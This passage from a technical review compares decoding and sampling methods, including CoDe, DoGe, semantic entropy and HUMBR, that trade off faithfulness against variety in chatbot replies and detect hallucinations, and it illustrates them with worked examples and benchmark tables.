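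Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used this comparison to make models pay more attention to their sources. They gave the language model LLaMA a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", as its outdated training data suggested. Their remedy, context-aware decoding, amplifies whatever the source $c$ changes in the prediction for a query $x$:

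$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

A larger $\alpha$ pushes the reply further from what the model would have written from memory. Shi and colleagues tested this on documents where a random name replaced the right answer, so a faithful model should give that name. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. This gain is only in faithfulness to the document, since the answers counted as correct are false. The method also helped most models on ordinary documents, but the larger of two FLAN-T5 models fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

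Context-aware decoding does nothing to encourage variety. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, tried to get both by scoring candidate words. Their method takes the four most probable next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha-\beta)\,p(v) \;-\; \alpha \max_{i}\, \text{sim}(v, y_i) \;+\; \beta \max_{j}\, \text{sim}(v, k_j)$$

The first term is the model's own probability. The second penalises similarity to any token $y_i$ already in the reply, and the third rewards similarity to any token $k_j$ in the source. The model's internal vectors for the tokens determine how similar they are. Contrastive search, an older method, has only the first two terms.

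The third term matters because a penalty for repetition can itself cause hallucination. In one test, contrastive search summarised a news story about a young footballer on trial at West Ham. Having already used the club's name, it placed the trial at "Upton Park", which the article didn't support. Suppose, for example, that "West Ham" has a probability of 0.6 and a similarity of 1 to earlier words, while "Upton Park" has 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.6$, contrastive search scores them at −0.36 and −0.18, so it chooses "Upton Park". Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.3 each. If each name is as similar to the source as it is to the earlier words, the penalty and the reward cancel out, and "West Ham" scores higher, at 0.24 against 0.12.

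On Wizard of Wikipedia, the new term raised the faithfulness score of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) from 27.5 to 45.1 and lowered its diversity score from 93.2 to 82.8. Diversity dropped much further in a smaller model, from 86.8 to 56.5, and less in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), from 99.1 to 95.8. However, this diversity score measures how rarely a reply repeats its own word sequences, so a chatbot that gave every user the same sentence could get a perfect score. These results show that the method mostly avoids loops, but they are little evidence of whether its replies differ from one another. The human evaluation covered 60 news summaries and no conversations.

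### DoGe: hiding the source from a confident model

*A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* introduces DoGe and attributes dull replies partly to the source text, which models tend to copy when they see it. To test whether randomness could fix this, Yang and colleagues first varied the temperature and top-p threshold on the seen topics of Wizard of Wikipedia. Throughout the range, the critic score fell as distinct-2 rose and copying declined, so more varied replies were less faithful.

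DoGe instead switches the source on and off from one token to the next. It computes a confidence score for each of the two predictions:

$$F = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H+1}} - \gamma$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token, $\gamma$ is a threshold, and $H$ is the entropy in bits, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. DoGe then follows one of two procedures:

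- If the score without the source is above zero, or if adding the source lowers the score, DoGe hides the source and draws a token by nucleus sampling.
- Otherwise, it shows the source and reranks the four most probable tokens. The reranking penalises repetition and rewards attention to the source and similarity to it.

The condition about a lower score lets the model vary its phrasing. A model has low confidence when it could open a reply in many good ways, so the threshold alone would bring in the source exactly where varied wording is harmless. If the source lowers the model's confidence further, Yang and colleagues infer that the next word doesn't depend on the source.

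Suppose the source states that the basketball player Michael Jordan played 15 seasons. Without the source, the model gives "14" a probability of 0.7 and "15" a probability of 0.3. With it, "15" has 0.8 and "14" has 0.2. Before the threshold $\gamma$ is subtracted, the confidence scores are 0.61 without the source and 0.68 with it. If $\gamma$ is 0.65, DoGe uses the source. If $\gamma$ is 0.60, it hides the source and gives the wrong number in 70% of replies. A model that wrongly gives "14" a probability of 0.99 without the source scores 0.96, so DoGe would hide the source at almost any threshold, even though this model is the most likely to answer wrongly without it.

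Such cases seem to have been uncommon in the tests, perhaps because models are fairly accurate on the popular topics in Wizard of Wikipedia. The table gives results for LLaMA2-chat-7B on seen topics. GPT-4 judged factuality on a sample of 200 replies.

| Decoding | Distinct-2 | Critic score | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40.3 | 31.5 | 87.0% |
| Beam search | 41.9 | 42.8 | 87.5% |
| Nucleus | 44.6 | 25.3 | 81.5% |
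| DoGe | 49.6 | 43.9 | 87.5% |

Plain beam search nearly matched DoGe on faithfulness. It scored slightly higher on unseen topics (43.7 against 43.2) and, with the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, on seen topics (55.0 against 54.2). DoGe's advantage over beam search is therefore mainly in variety of wording, where it led by nearly eight points. That advantage still matters, because nucleus sampling gained less variety than DoGe and lost a lot of faithfulness.

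Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When the source was always visible, the critic score barely changed (43.7), but distinct-2 fell to 45.4. Without the reranking, the critic score dropped to 31.0, about the same as for greedy decoding. Hiding the source therefore added some variety, while the reranking accounted for nearly all the gain in faithfulness.

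Human annotators compared 100 replies and preferred DoGe's for factuality over those from the other methods in the comparison. GPT-4 also rated DoGe's replies as slightly more natural, informative and coherent than those from greedy decoding, but its ratings did not cover beam search, DoGe's closest rival on faithfulness.

### CoDe: blending the two predictions

An overlapping team replaced the switch with a blend. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, call their method collaborative decoding, or CoDe. For conversation $x$ and source $k$, it computes

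$$p_{\text{CoDe}}(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})^{\alpha}\; p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the prediction made with the source. The hope is that the prediction made without the source contributes natural phrasing and the other contributes the facts.

In the Jordan example with a weight of 0.7, "15" scores $0.8^{0.7} \times 0.3^{0.3} = 0.596$ and "14" scores $0.2^{0.7} \times 0.7^{0.3} = 0.291$. Dividing by their sum, 0.887, gives "15" a probability of 0.67. Context-aware decoding uses the same formula with a weight above 1, so a single scale covers both methods:

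| Weight on the source | Decoding | Probability of "15" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source ignored | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | CoDe | 0.67 |
| 1 | Ordinary decoding with the source | 0.80 |
| 2 | Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 0.97 |

The blend makes the right number less probable than it would be if the model used only the source. CoDe still picks "15" here, because it always takes the highest-scoring token and "15" still scores highest. But the blend leaves a smaller margin for error wherever the model's memory is wrong.

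CoDe recalculates the weight for every token:

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta\, C_k}{C_c + \delta\, C_k}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H+\eta}}, \qquad \delta = \gamma \exp(\text{JSD})$$

$C_k$ and $C_c$ are the model's confidence with and without the source, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two predictions differ and is zero if they are identical. The source therefore gets more weight when it makes the model confident or contradicts the model's memory. With the researchers' setting of $\gamma = 3$, the weight in the Jordan example is about 0.8, and the probability of "15" is 0.72.

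This formula also fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives "14" a probability of 0.99 without the source, the weight on the source drops to about 0.6, and "14" ends up with a probability of more than 0.7. The predictions now disagree more, but disagreement can never raise $\delta$ to three times its minimum, whereas the confidence score grows many times over as the entropy approaches zero.

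CoDe therefore has a second stage, which reranks the four most probable tokens by

$$(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{CoDe}}(y_t) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\max_i\, \text{sim}(y_t, k_i) + \max_j\, \text{att}(y_t, k_j)\Big]$$

with $\beta = 0.6$. The rewards in brackets are the token's similarity to the closest source token and the most attention it pays to any source token. In the researchers' own illustration, which also uses Jordan's seasons, "14" leads before the reranking and "15" afterwards. The reranking won't always succeed, however. To overtake "14" in the confidently wrong case, "15" would need a combined lead of more than half a point on the two rewards, and numbers this similar may have similar scores.

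### What CoDe achieved on FaithDial

Yang and colleagues compared CoDe with ten other decoding methods on FaithDial, a corrected version of the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Every method received the source sentence that human annotators had chosen as correct. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, and higher is better in every column.

| Decoding | Diversity | Creative use of source | Critic score | Judged faithful |
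|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 86.9% |
| Beam search | 30.8 | 25.6 | 31.3 | 89.3% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 21.8 | 75.3% |
| Factual-nucleus | 34.1 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 82.0% |
| Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search | 32.8 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 88.1% |
| Context-aware decoding | 29.2 | 21.7 | 32.1 | 90.4% |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 90.8% |

Diversity is an average of distinct-1 to distinct-4. The last column gives scores from a language model that Yang and colleagues trained to recognise hallucinations in dialogue. These scores are much higher than the critic's, partly because the critic also penalises subjective remarks.

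CoDe was almost as diverse as top-k sampling, and the judge accepted 15.5 percentage points more of its replies. No other method in the table came close to this combination. Factual-nucleus sampling was only a compromise between greedy decoding and ordinary nucleus sampling, which scored 35.6 for diversity and 79.7% for faithfulness. Its scores lie almost exactly on a straight line between those of the other two methods.

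Five annotators also compared replies to 200 FaithDial prompts and preferred CoDe for faithfulness over every alternative tested. They chose it as the more natural 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as nucleus sampling. For creativity, they chose it 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding and 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding. GPT-4.1 also rated replies on six criteria and scored CoDe above greedy decoding on nearly all of them.

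The sample replies suggest why people liked CoDe. In a chat about the Chicago Bulls, context-aware decoding repeated the sentence about Jordan's 15 seasons almost word for word. CoDe opened with an exclamation, gave the same fact, and asked whether Jordan was the reason the user liked the Bulls. The exclamation and question make the reply livelier without adding any claim that could be false.

CoDe does less well in another example. A user asks for Madonna's most famous songs, but the source lists albums. Greedy decoding names four songs, including "American Pie", which the researchers count as a mistake because Madonna's version is a cover. CoDe's reply is faithful to the source, but it lists four albums instead of songs and then asks which song the user likes most.

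The pattern across the other models' results matters more than any single comparison. This table gives the share of FaithDial replies that the judge accepted as faithful.

| Model | Greedy | Top-k | CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 86.9% | 75.3% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 87.0% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.5% | 85.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 88.7% | 92.8% |
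| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

Top-k sampling lowered faithfulness by nearly 12 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but by less than one in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, the drop shrank from 5.1 points in the smallest model to 0.3 in the largest, and CoDe's gain over greedy decoding shrank from 2.4 points to 0.7. In the largest Qwen model, top-k sampling was practically as diverse as CoDe (38.5 against 38.6) and used the source clearly more creatively (43.8 against 39.6), while the judge accepted only one percentage point fewer of its replies. A developer using that model would have little reason to replace top-k sampling with CoDe.

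### Whether the trade-off is broken

The main reason to doubt that CoDe breaks the trade-off, as its paper's title claims, is its score for creative use of the source. This score is coverage, the share of a reply's words that also occur in the source, divided by the square root of density, which measures copying. It is therefore higher for replies that take a lot from the source in small pieces. The blend was meant to reduce copying, among other faults, but CoDe scored 29.9, no better than greedy decoding's 30.0, and slightly lower than greedy decoding on the seen topics of Wizard of Wikipedia (27.7 against 28.7).

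Yang and colleagues' best argument in reply is that CoDe copies less than other methods that improve faithfulness. Beam search and context-aware decoding come closest to CoDe's judged faithfulness, but they score only 25.6 and 21.7 for creative use. Compared with greedy decoding, CoDe improves faithfulness and diversity without meaningfully more copying. The human preferences also support this, although the annotators' instructions defined creativity as presenting knowledge in an interesting way that encourages further conversation. A response can do that by ending with a question, even if it copies just as much.

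The reply shows that CoDe balances faithfulness and expressiveness better than its rivals, but the method still has a trade-off. When Yang and colleagues removed the reranking, creative use rose from 29.9 to 33.9 and judged faithfulness fell from 90.8% to 85.5%, below greedy decoding. The blend alone therefore gains expressiveness but loses faithfulness, much as sampling does. When they kept the reranking but removed the prediction made without the source, judged faithfulness stayed at 90.8%, creative use fell to 27.3, and diversity fell by only half a point. As with DoGe, the faithfulness comes from rewarding closeness to the source.

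CoDe also cannot vary its answer to a given prompt, because it always takes the highest-scoring token. Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search has the same limitation. Factual-nucleus sampling and DoGe keep some randomness, so their answers can vary.

Newer work tries to depend less on the model's confidence. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, blend the ordinary prediction, which uses both the question and the retrieved documents, with one that uses the documents but not the question:

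$$q(y_t) \propto p_{\text{full}}(y_t)^{1/(1+\rho_t)}\; p_{\text{docs}}(y_t)^{\rho_t/(1+\rho_t)}$$

The number $\rho_t$ rises with the disagreement between the two predictions and falls if the search system gave the documents low relevance scores. Neither prediction comes from memory alone, so a confident false memory can't directly reduce the weight on the documents, though it can in CoDe. Shihab and colleagues report better factual accuracy and citations than ordinary decoding on question answering and biographies, at similar fluency, but they don't claim more varied replies.

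However, a relevance score doesn't show whether a document is true. DoGe doesn't check this either, and Yang and colleagues warn that it is likely to repeat misinformation if its source is wrong. CoDe's tests avoided the problem by supplying hand-picked sentences. In ordinary use, a search system may return an irrelevant or outdated passage, and a method that keeps replies close to the source will then make them worse.

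The largest model in the CoDe tests had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the benefit for those models is unknown. Outside developers can't easily test it, because all the methods that compare predictions need the model's probabilities at every step, and most of the reranking also needs its internal vectors or attention weights. Companies that no longer let customers set the temperature are unlikely to provide this data. Speed is a smaller obstacle. An average FaithDial reply took 1.02 seconds with greedy decoding, 1.61 with DoGe and 2.15 with Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search.

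## The view that varied answers help catch hallucinations

The decoding methods are designed to produce a single reply that is both lively and accurate. Other researchers have the model answer the same prompt several times and use the differences between its answers to detect hallucinations. Invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, while facts the model has learned well tend to recur. If nearly every attempt dates the Flash's debut to October 1956, the date is probably right, whereas five different dates would suggest that the model is guessing. Users need to see only one of the answers, so on this view variety can make a chatbot more accurate without making its replies livelier.

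### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks a reply one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes the reply that the user will see.
2. It answers the same prompt several more times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.
3. A checker estimates how well each extra answer supports each sentence of the reply. One version of the checker compares word sequences, another compares embeddings, and a third asks a language model whether the extra answer supports the sentence.
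4. The system averages these judgements and flags sentences with little support.

Suppose a reply says the Flash debuted in October 1956, in an issue that sold 400,000 copies. If nine of ten extra answers support the date but only one supports the sales figure, the system flags the sales figure. The system doesn't need source text or access to the model's probabilities.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in the same year, measures how much whole answers differ in meaning. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, describe a version with three steps. First, the model samples several answers to a question. Next, a second model sorts them into groups by comparing each answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, they have the same meaning and the new answer joins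 the group. If it matches no group, it starts another. Finally, the system computes the entropy of the groups in bits, where $p(C_j)$ is the share of answers in group $C_j$:

$$SE = -\sum_j p(C_j)\log_2 p(C_j)$$

If eight of ten answers give October and two give November, the entropy is $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2$, or 0.72 bits. Other splits give the following values.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
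|---|---|
| All October (right) | 0 |
| Eight October, two November | 0.72 |
| Five different months, two answers each | 2.32 |
| All November (wrong) | 0 |

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "October 1956" and "He made his debut in October 1956" fall into the same group. It therefore measures variety of content, not wording. Distinct-n and embedding distance are both poor at separating content from wording.

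How well the method works depends on how often hallucinated answers have higher entropy than correct ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Li and colleagues tested three chatbots with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Each model gave its actual answer at a temperature of 0.05 and nine further answers at 0.8. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, and it beat the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model in six of the nine tests. Semantic entropy therefore helps detect hallucinations, but a developer who relied on it alone would miss many false answers and flag many true ones.

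Some false alarms come from questions with several good answers. When asked where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body, Llama 3 correctly answered that the body's cells produce it. Its other answers mentioned enzymes, certain white blood cells and a reaction between oxygen and hydrogen, and this variety raised the entropy. This is a serious problem in conversation, where good replies to the same message often differ in content. Checking separate claims, as SelfCheckGPT does, probably suits dialogue better than comparing whole replies, although a true detail can still look unsupported if the other replies leave it out.

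### Identical wrong answers

Ten identical false answers have the same entropy as ten identical true ones, so comparing samples cannot distinguish them. If a model gives the wrong month, November, a probability of 0.99, all ten samples will be November about 90% of the time. In a pilot test by Li and colleagues, Llama 3 answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten attempts. When asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in the 2016 Super Bowl, for example, a model answered "Orange" every time. Orange is one of the team's usual colours, but the Broncos wore white in that game.

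They tried to solve the problem by training models to vary their answers more. Their first method pairs each training question with several correct answers that differ only in wording. A language model writes these paraphrases one after another, at temperatures rising from 0.7 to 1.1, and a judge discards any set in which the answers disagree. The second uses preference training, which teaches a model to make one response more likely than another. The preferred response is a list of varied phrasings of the right answer, and the rejected one is a list of near-identical phrasings.

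Both methods train the model to vary only its wording, but they also made the content of its answers vary more when it was wrong. After training, the answers about the Broncos included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. Before training, the model answered "Water" nine times when asked what substance yields oxygen and hydrogen through electrolysis. Its answers after training were wordier, but all of them still mentioned water. A likely explanation is that training discourages the model from repeating the phrase it uses most. The alternatives are paraphrases if it has learned the fact well and other guesses if it hasn't.

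Detection improved as a result. With the threshold set to let through 80% of correct answers, the share of hallucinated answers it let through fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions from Google users and from 30.3% to 22.4% on the Wikipedia questions. Simply raising the temperature to 1.0 or 1.2 worked less well in all 18 comparisons, though each comparison used whichever trained version had scored best.

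Some of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself rather than from variety. On trivia questions, ordinary fine-tuning without paraphrases raised a Qwen model's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80, and both variety methods together raised it to 0.84. The training could also make answers less accurate. Llama 3's accuracy on trivia fell from 69.3% to 60.8% with the paraphrased examples and to 55.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Preference training alone looks like the better choice for this model, because it left accuracy almost unchanged at 69.5% and raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82.

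A developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original model for replies and using the retrained copy only to check them. With Qwen, the copy's semantic entropy detected the original model's errors better than the original's own semantic entropy did on all three sets of questions. With Llama and Mistral, it did so in only one of six tests.

### Whether the signal survives in assistants

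Sampling-based detection assumes that wrong answers vary more than right ones. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems with models from the Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron families. The researchers collected up to 32 attempts at each problem from each model and measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct responses. The score is 1 if all responses are identical. If eight responses are identical and two others match each other but have nothing in common with the eight, it is about 1.65.

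In base models, which have had no post-training, wrong attempts were clearly more varied than right ones. But in instruction-tuned models, which people use as assistants, the gap was small and sometimes reversed. Post-training tends to make a model's outputs less varied overall. If it also removes the difference in variety between right and wrong attempts, the method will work worst on assistants, where developers need it most.

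That conclusion would go further than the evidence. The Vendi score in this study compares whole reasoning attempts, so two attempts can look alike and still end in different answers. The models Li and colleagues tested were also instruction-tuned, yet semantic entropy still detected some of their errors. Mathematics problems may behave differently from questions about facts, which need less reasoning.

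Another method looks for instability within one conversation instead of across separate attempts. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, keep the model's first answer and continue the conversation to 20 turns with prompts such as "Great! Continue" and requests to reflect on what it has written so far. At each turn $k$, a small classifier reads the model's internal state and gives a score $S_k$ for how likely the latest answer is to be a hallucination. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this series:

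$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k |S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}|$$

If the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 and back to 0.3, the result is 1.2. A steady rise from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0. Conversations that begin with a false answer tend to contain more of these jumps. In one example, a model had to divide 14 cookies equally between two guests and answered five each. When prompted to analyse the problem, it corrected this to seven, then went back to five on the grounds that the family might save some cookies.

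The researchers trained the classifier on one kind of question and tested it on others. SpikeScore's average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 across four models from two families, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for semantic entropy. Its lead over the best rival method was about 0.04 for the larger model in each family but less than 0.01 for the smaller one. When the models answered from retrieved documents, SpikeScore's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.87, which suggests it could also be useful in knowledge-grounded dialogue.

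Since SpikeScore depends on a model changing its position, training a model to be consistent across turns might hide the signal. Deng and colleagues compared two models with versions that other developers had trained for more coherent conversations. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.741 to 0.746 in one pair and from 0.747 to 0.749 in the other. They attribute this to the training making true and false conversations steadier by about the same amount, which preserves the difference between them. Instructing models never to contradict the user or point out errors also had little effect, lowering AUROC by at most 0.016 in four models.

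These results are encouraging, but they come from only two pairs of fairly small models, and one of the consistency-trained models was designed mainly for using tools. The study also doesn't report how much more consistent the trained versions were. Stronger training could still hide the signal without necessarily stopping errors from carrying over between turns. SpikeScore also needs up to 19 extra turns for each answer and, in its best form, access to the model's internal state.

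However, anyone can ask a public chatbot the same question again. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact did this for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, putting the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers by hand, partly on whether they stayed materially the same over time and across phrasings. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID.

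Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also gave outdated information and presented rules for one part of the UK as applying everywhere. These mistakes can easily recur day after day, so asking again may not reveal them. A changed answer is also harder to interpret on a public chatbot, because the company may have updated the model or its search results between questions.

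### Choosing a reply by agreement

Agreement can also help decide which reply the user sees. The simplest method is majority voting, which samples several answers from the model and returns the most common one. Suppose the correct answer is October, the model gives it a probability of 0.60, and the system samples eleven answers. October will be the majority answer about 75% of the time, so voting is right more often than a single sample. But if the model gives November a probability of 0.60 instead, voting makes the error more frequent.

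For an answer that is a single token, voting does the same thing as greedy decoding but takes more compute, since both favour the most probable token. Voting is more useful when a model can reach the same answer by many phrasings or lines of reasoning, because it adds up their probabilities, even though each may be improbable.

Full replies seldom match word for word, so there may be no most common one. Minimum Bayes risk selection instead picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to all the others. If $U(c_i, c_j)$ is the similarity between two of $N$ candidates, the chosen reply is

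$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c_i} \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} U(c_i, c_j)$$

Suppose replies A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while reply C has a similarity of 0.3 to A and 0.4 to B. The averages are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.35 for C, so the system picks B.

*Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes HUMBR, a version developed at Meta. Its similarity score weights embeddings at about 0.6 and gives the rest to ROUGE-L, a measure of shared words in the same order. The system abstains if the best candidate's average similarity is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would return none of the three replies in the example.

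On public benchmarks, HUMBR chose among eight candidates, four from a Llama model and four from a Gemini model, and could not abstain. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other two benchmarks cover legal reasoning. The table compares HUMBR with greedy decoding and with universal self-consistency, in which a language model reads the candidates and picks the most consistent one. The last row shows the candidate that best matched the reference answer, which a real system wouldn't have.

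| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Legal interpretation, balanced accuracy | Legal rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.5% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Universal self-consistency | 76.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| Best match to reference | 81.5% | 67.1% | 53.9% |

HUMBR did best among the usable methods on every test, including TruthfulQA, even though models might agree on the popular misconceptions it tests. In legal interpretation, however, HUMBR scored 17 points below the best match among the candidates, so it often failed to select a better answer that was available.

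The similarity score may cause some mistakes. "He first appeared in October 1956" and "He first appeared in November 1956" share five of their six words in the same order, for a ROUGE-L of 0.83. "His debut came in October 1956" gives the same date as the first sentence but shares just three words with it and scores 0.50. Embeddings often miss such small differences too. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by checking whether two answers entail each other.

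Meta also used HUMBR to draft explanations of regulations for its engineers. Four models each wrote one draft at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, giving 16 candidates. In blind comparisons, legal experts preferred the draft HUMBR selected to a human draft in 30 of 37 cases, and to the draft universal self-consistency selected in 17 of 19. HUMBR's drafts contradicted the source less often than the human ones (2.5% against 4.7%), but they contained uncited references twice as often (25.2% against 12.4%). Many of these were figures that a model had calculated from the source, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge are technically extrinsic hallucinations. Agreement among models therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The trial also didn't include a comparison with a single model, so it doesn't measure how much the extra candidates reduced hallucination.

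Fang and colleagues prove that selection by agreement approaches the truth if right answers cluster together and hallucinations scatter. They also calculate how much the guarantee weakens when samples from the same model tend to make the same errors. If $K$ models each provide $M$ samples, and the errors within a model have a correlation of $\rho$, the samples are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

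$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{KM}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

With four models and four samples each, the 16 candidates are equivalent to 16 independent ones if the correlation $\rho$ is 0, 6.4 if it is 0.5, and 4 if it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, unlimited sampling from the same four models would be equivalent to at most 8 independent answers. In one of the researchers' examples, increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability that hallucinations win the vote from roughly one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

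The true risk could be higher still, because the calculation assumes that different models make mistakes independently. Models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same mistake. Sampling a model at different temperatures, as Meta did, is one way to reduce the correlation between its answers, but some commercial models no longer accept temperature settings.

### Variety inside the model

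Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) apply the same mathematics within a single model in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*. Their method, ND-LoRA, runs the input through several parallel streams that share most of the model's parameters, but each stream has its own small set of adjustments. The model combines the streams' internal results into one reply, so users see no more variety than before. The internal computations vary so that their errors can cancel out.

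If $P$ streams have errors with an average variance of $\bar\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of their combined error is

$$\bar\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\bar\rho}{P}+\bar\rho\right)$$

Four uncorrelated streams reduce the variance to a quarter, while four perfectly correlated ones don't reduce it at all. The expression in brackets is 1 divided by HUMBR's effective sample size for a single model. Parallel streams tend to become nearly identical during training, so ND-LoRA adds a penalty for correlations between different features across streams.

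The researchers tested the method on a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They report that it reduced hallucination by up to 25.6%, and by 14.6% on average across six benchmarks. These figures are relative increases in benchmark scores, not falls in the share of false replies. The largest increase was a rise from about 0.40 to 0.50 on the summary part of HaluEval, in which a model judges whether a text contains a hallucination. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this yes-or-no task, so the improved model was still not good at it. The score for judging dialogue replies rose by 12.8%, to 0.516. Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the influence of the source text, improved the six scores by 4.1% on average.

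The version with the least correlated streams improved the scores by 4.9%, while a version with more correlated streams, which adjusted only the model's attention components, improved them by 12.8%. Adding streams helped only up to a point, usually two to eight streams, depending on the task.

On three tests of factual recall (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), a single stream did best. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar expected this, because combining streams can cancel errors that differ between them but can't add knowledge that the model lacks. For example, if the model never learned when the Flash first appeared, no stream can supply the date.

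## The view that facts should stay fixed and only wording should vary

When a model lacks a fact, it should probably say it doesn't know. This suggests another view, that no single balance between variety and accuracy is right. On this view, a chatbot should vary its stories, suggestions and phrasing freely, keep its factual claims the same from one reply to the next, and abstain when it has no reliable answer. Different researchers have argued for separate parts of this view.

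### Matching variety to the request

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds by what should differ between two replies.

| Request | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Question with several right answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
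| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

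In this method, the model first classifies the request, then receives an instruction written for that type. Earlier methods simply asked for "a different answer". For a maths problem, the model is now told that there is one correct answer but several ways to reach it, and is asked for another way.

Jain and colleagues tried this on five models and 344 prompts, with five replies to each prompt. On questions with one right answer, high temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the new instructions, the three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) consistently gave a single answer. On maths problems, the models used two or three different methods with the new instructions, but not with the general requests.

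All five replies can still repeat the same wrong answer. They also weren't independent, because the model wrote them all at once or with the earlier ones in its context. Keeping facts fixed in this way removes the disagreement that SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy rely on, so a developer who also wanted to use those checks would have to draw separate samples for them. Accuracy on short factual questions held up and in some cases improved.

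Jain and colleagues also question whether variety reduces quality. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's quality fell sharply as variety rose. When both measures depended on the task, the fall was negligible. They make a good case about how to measure variety. In a study with 22 annotators, language models that judged variety by the eight categories agreed closely with people (a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94), while embedding distance reached 0.78 and vocabulary 0.63. On questions with one right answer, the correlations for those two measures were only 0.43 and 0.25. This is unsurprising, since changing a month barely affects either measure.

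But the comparison of variety and quality leaves out the questions with one right answer, where variety is most obviously an error. The quality scores also came from language models using checklists, which is not the same as checking facts. The result is therefore better evidence about dullness than about hallucination. The method also depends on classifying the request correctly. Commercial models did this about 85% of the time, while open-weight models did so only about half the time and showed a more noticeable trade-off.

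### Why guessing pays

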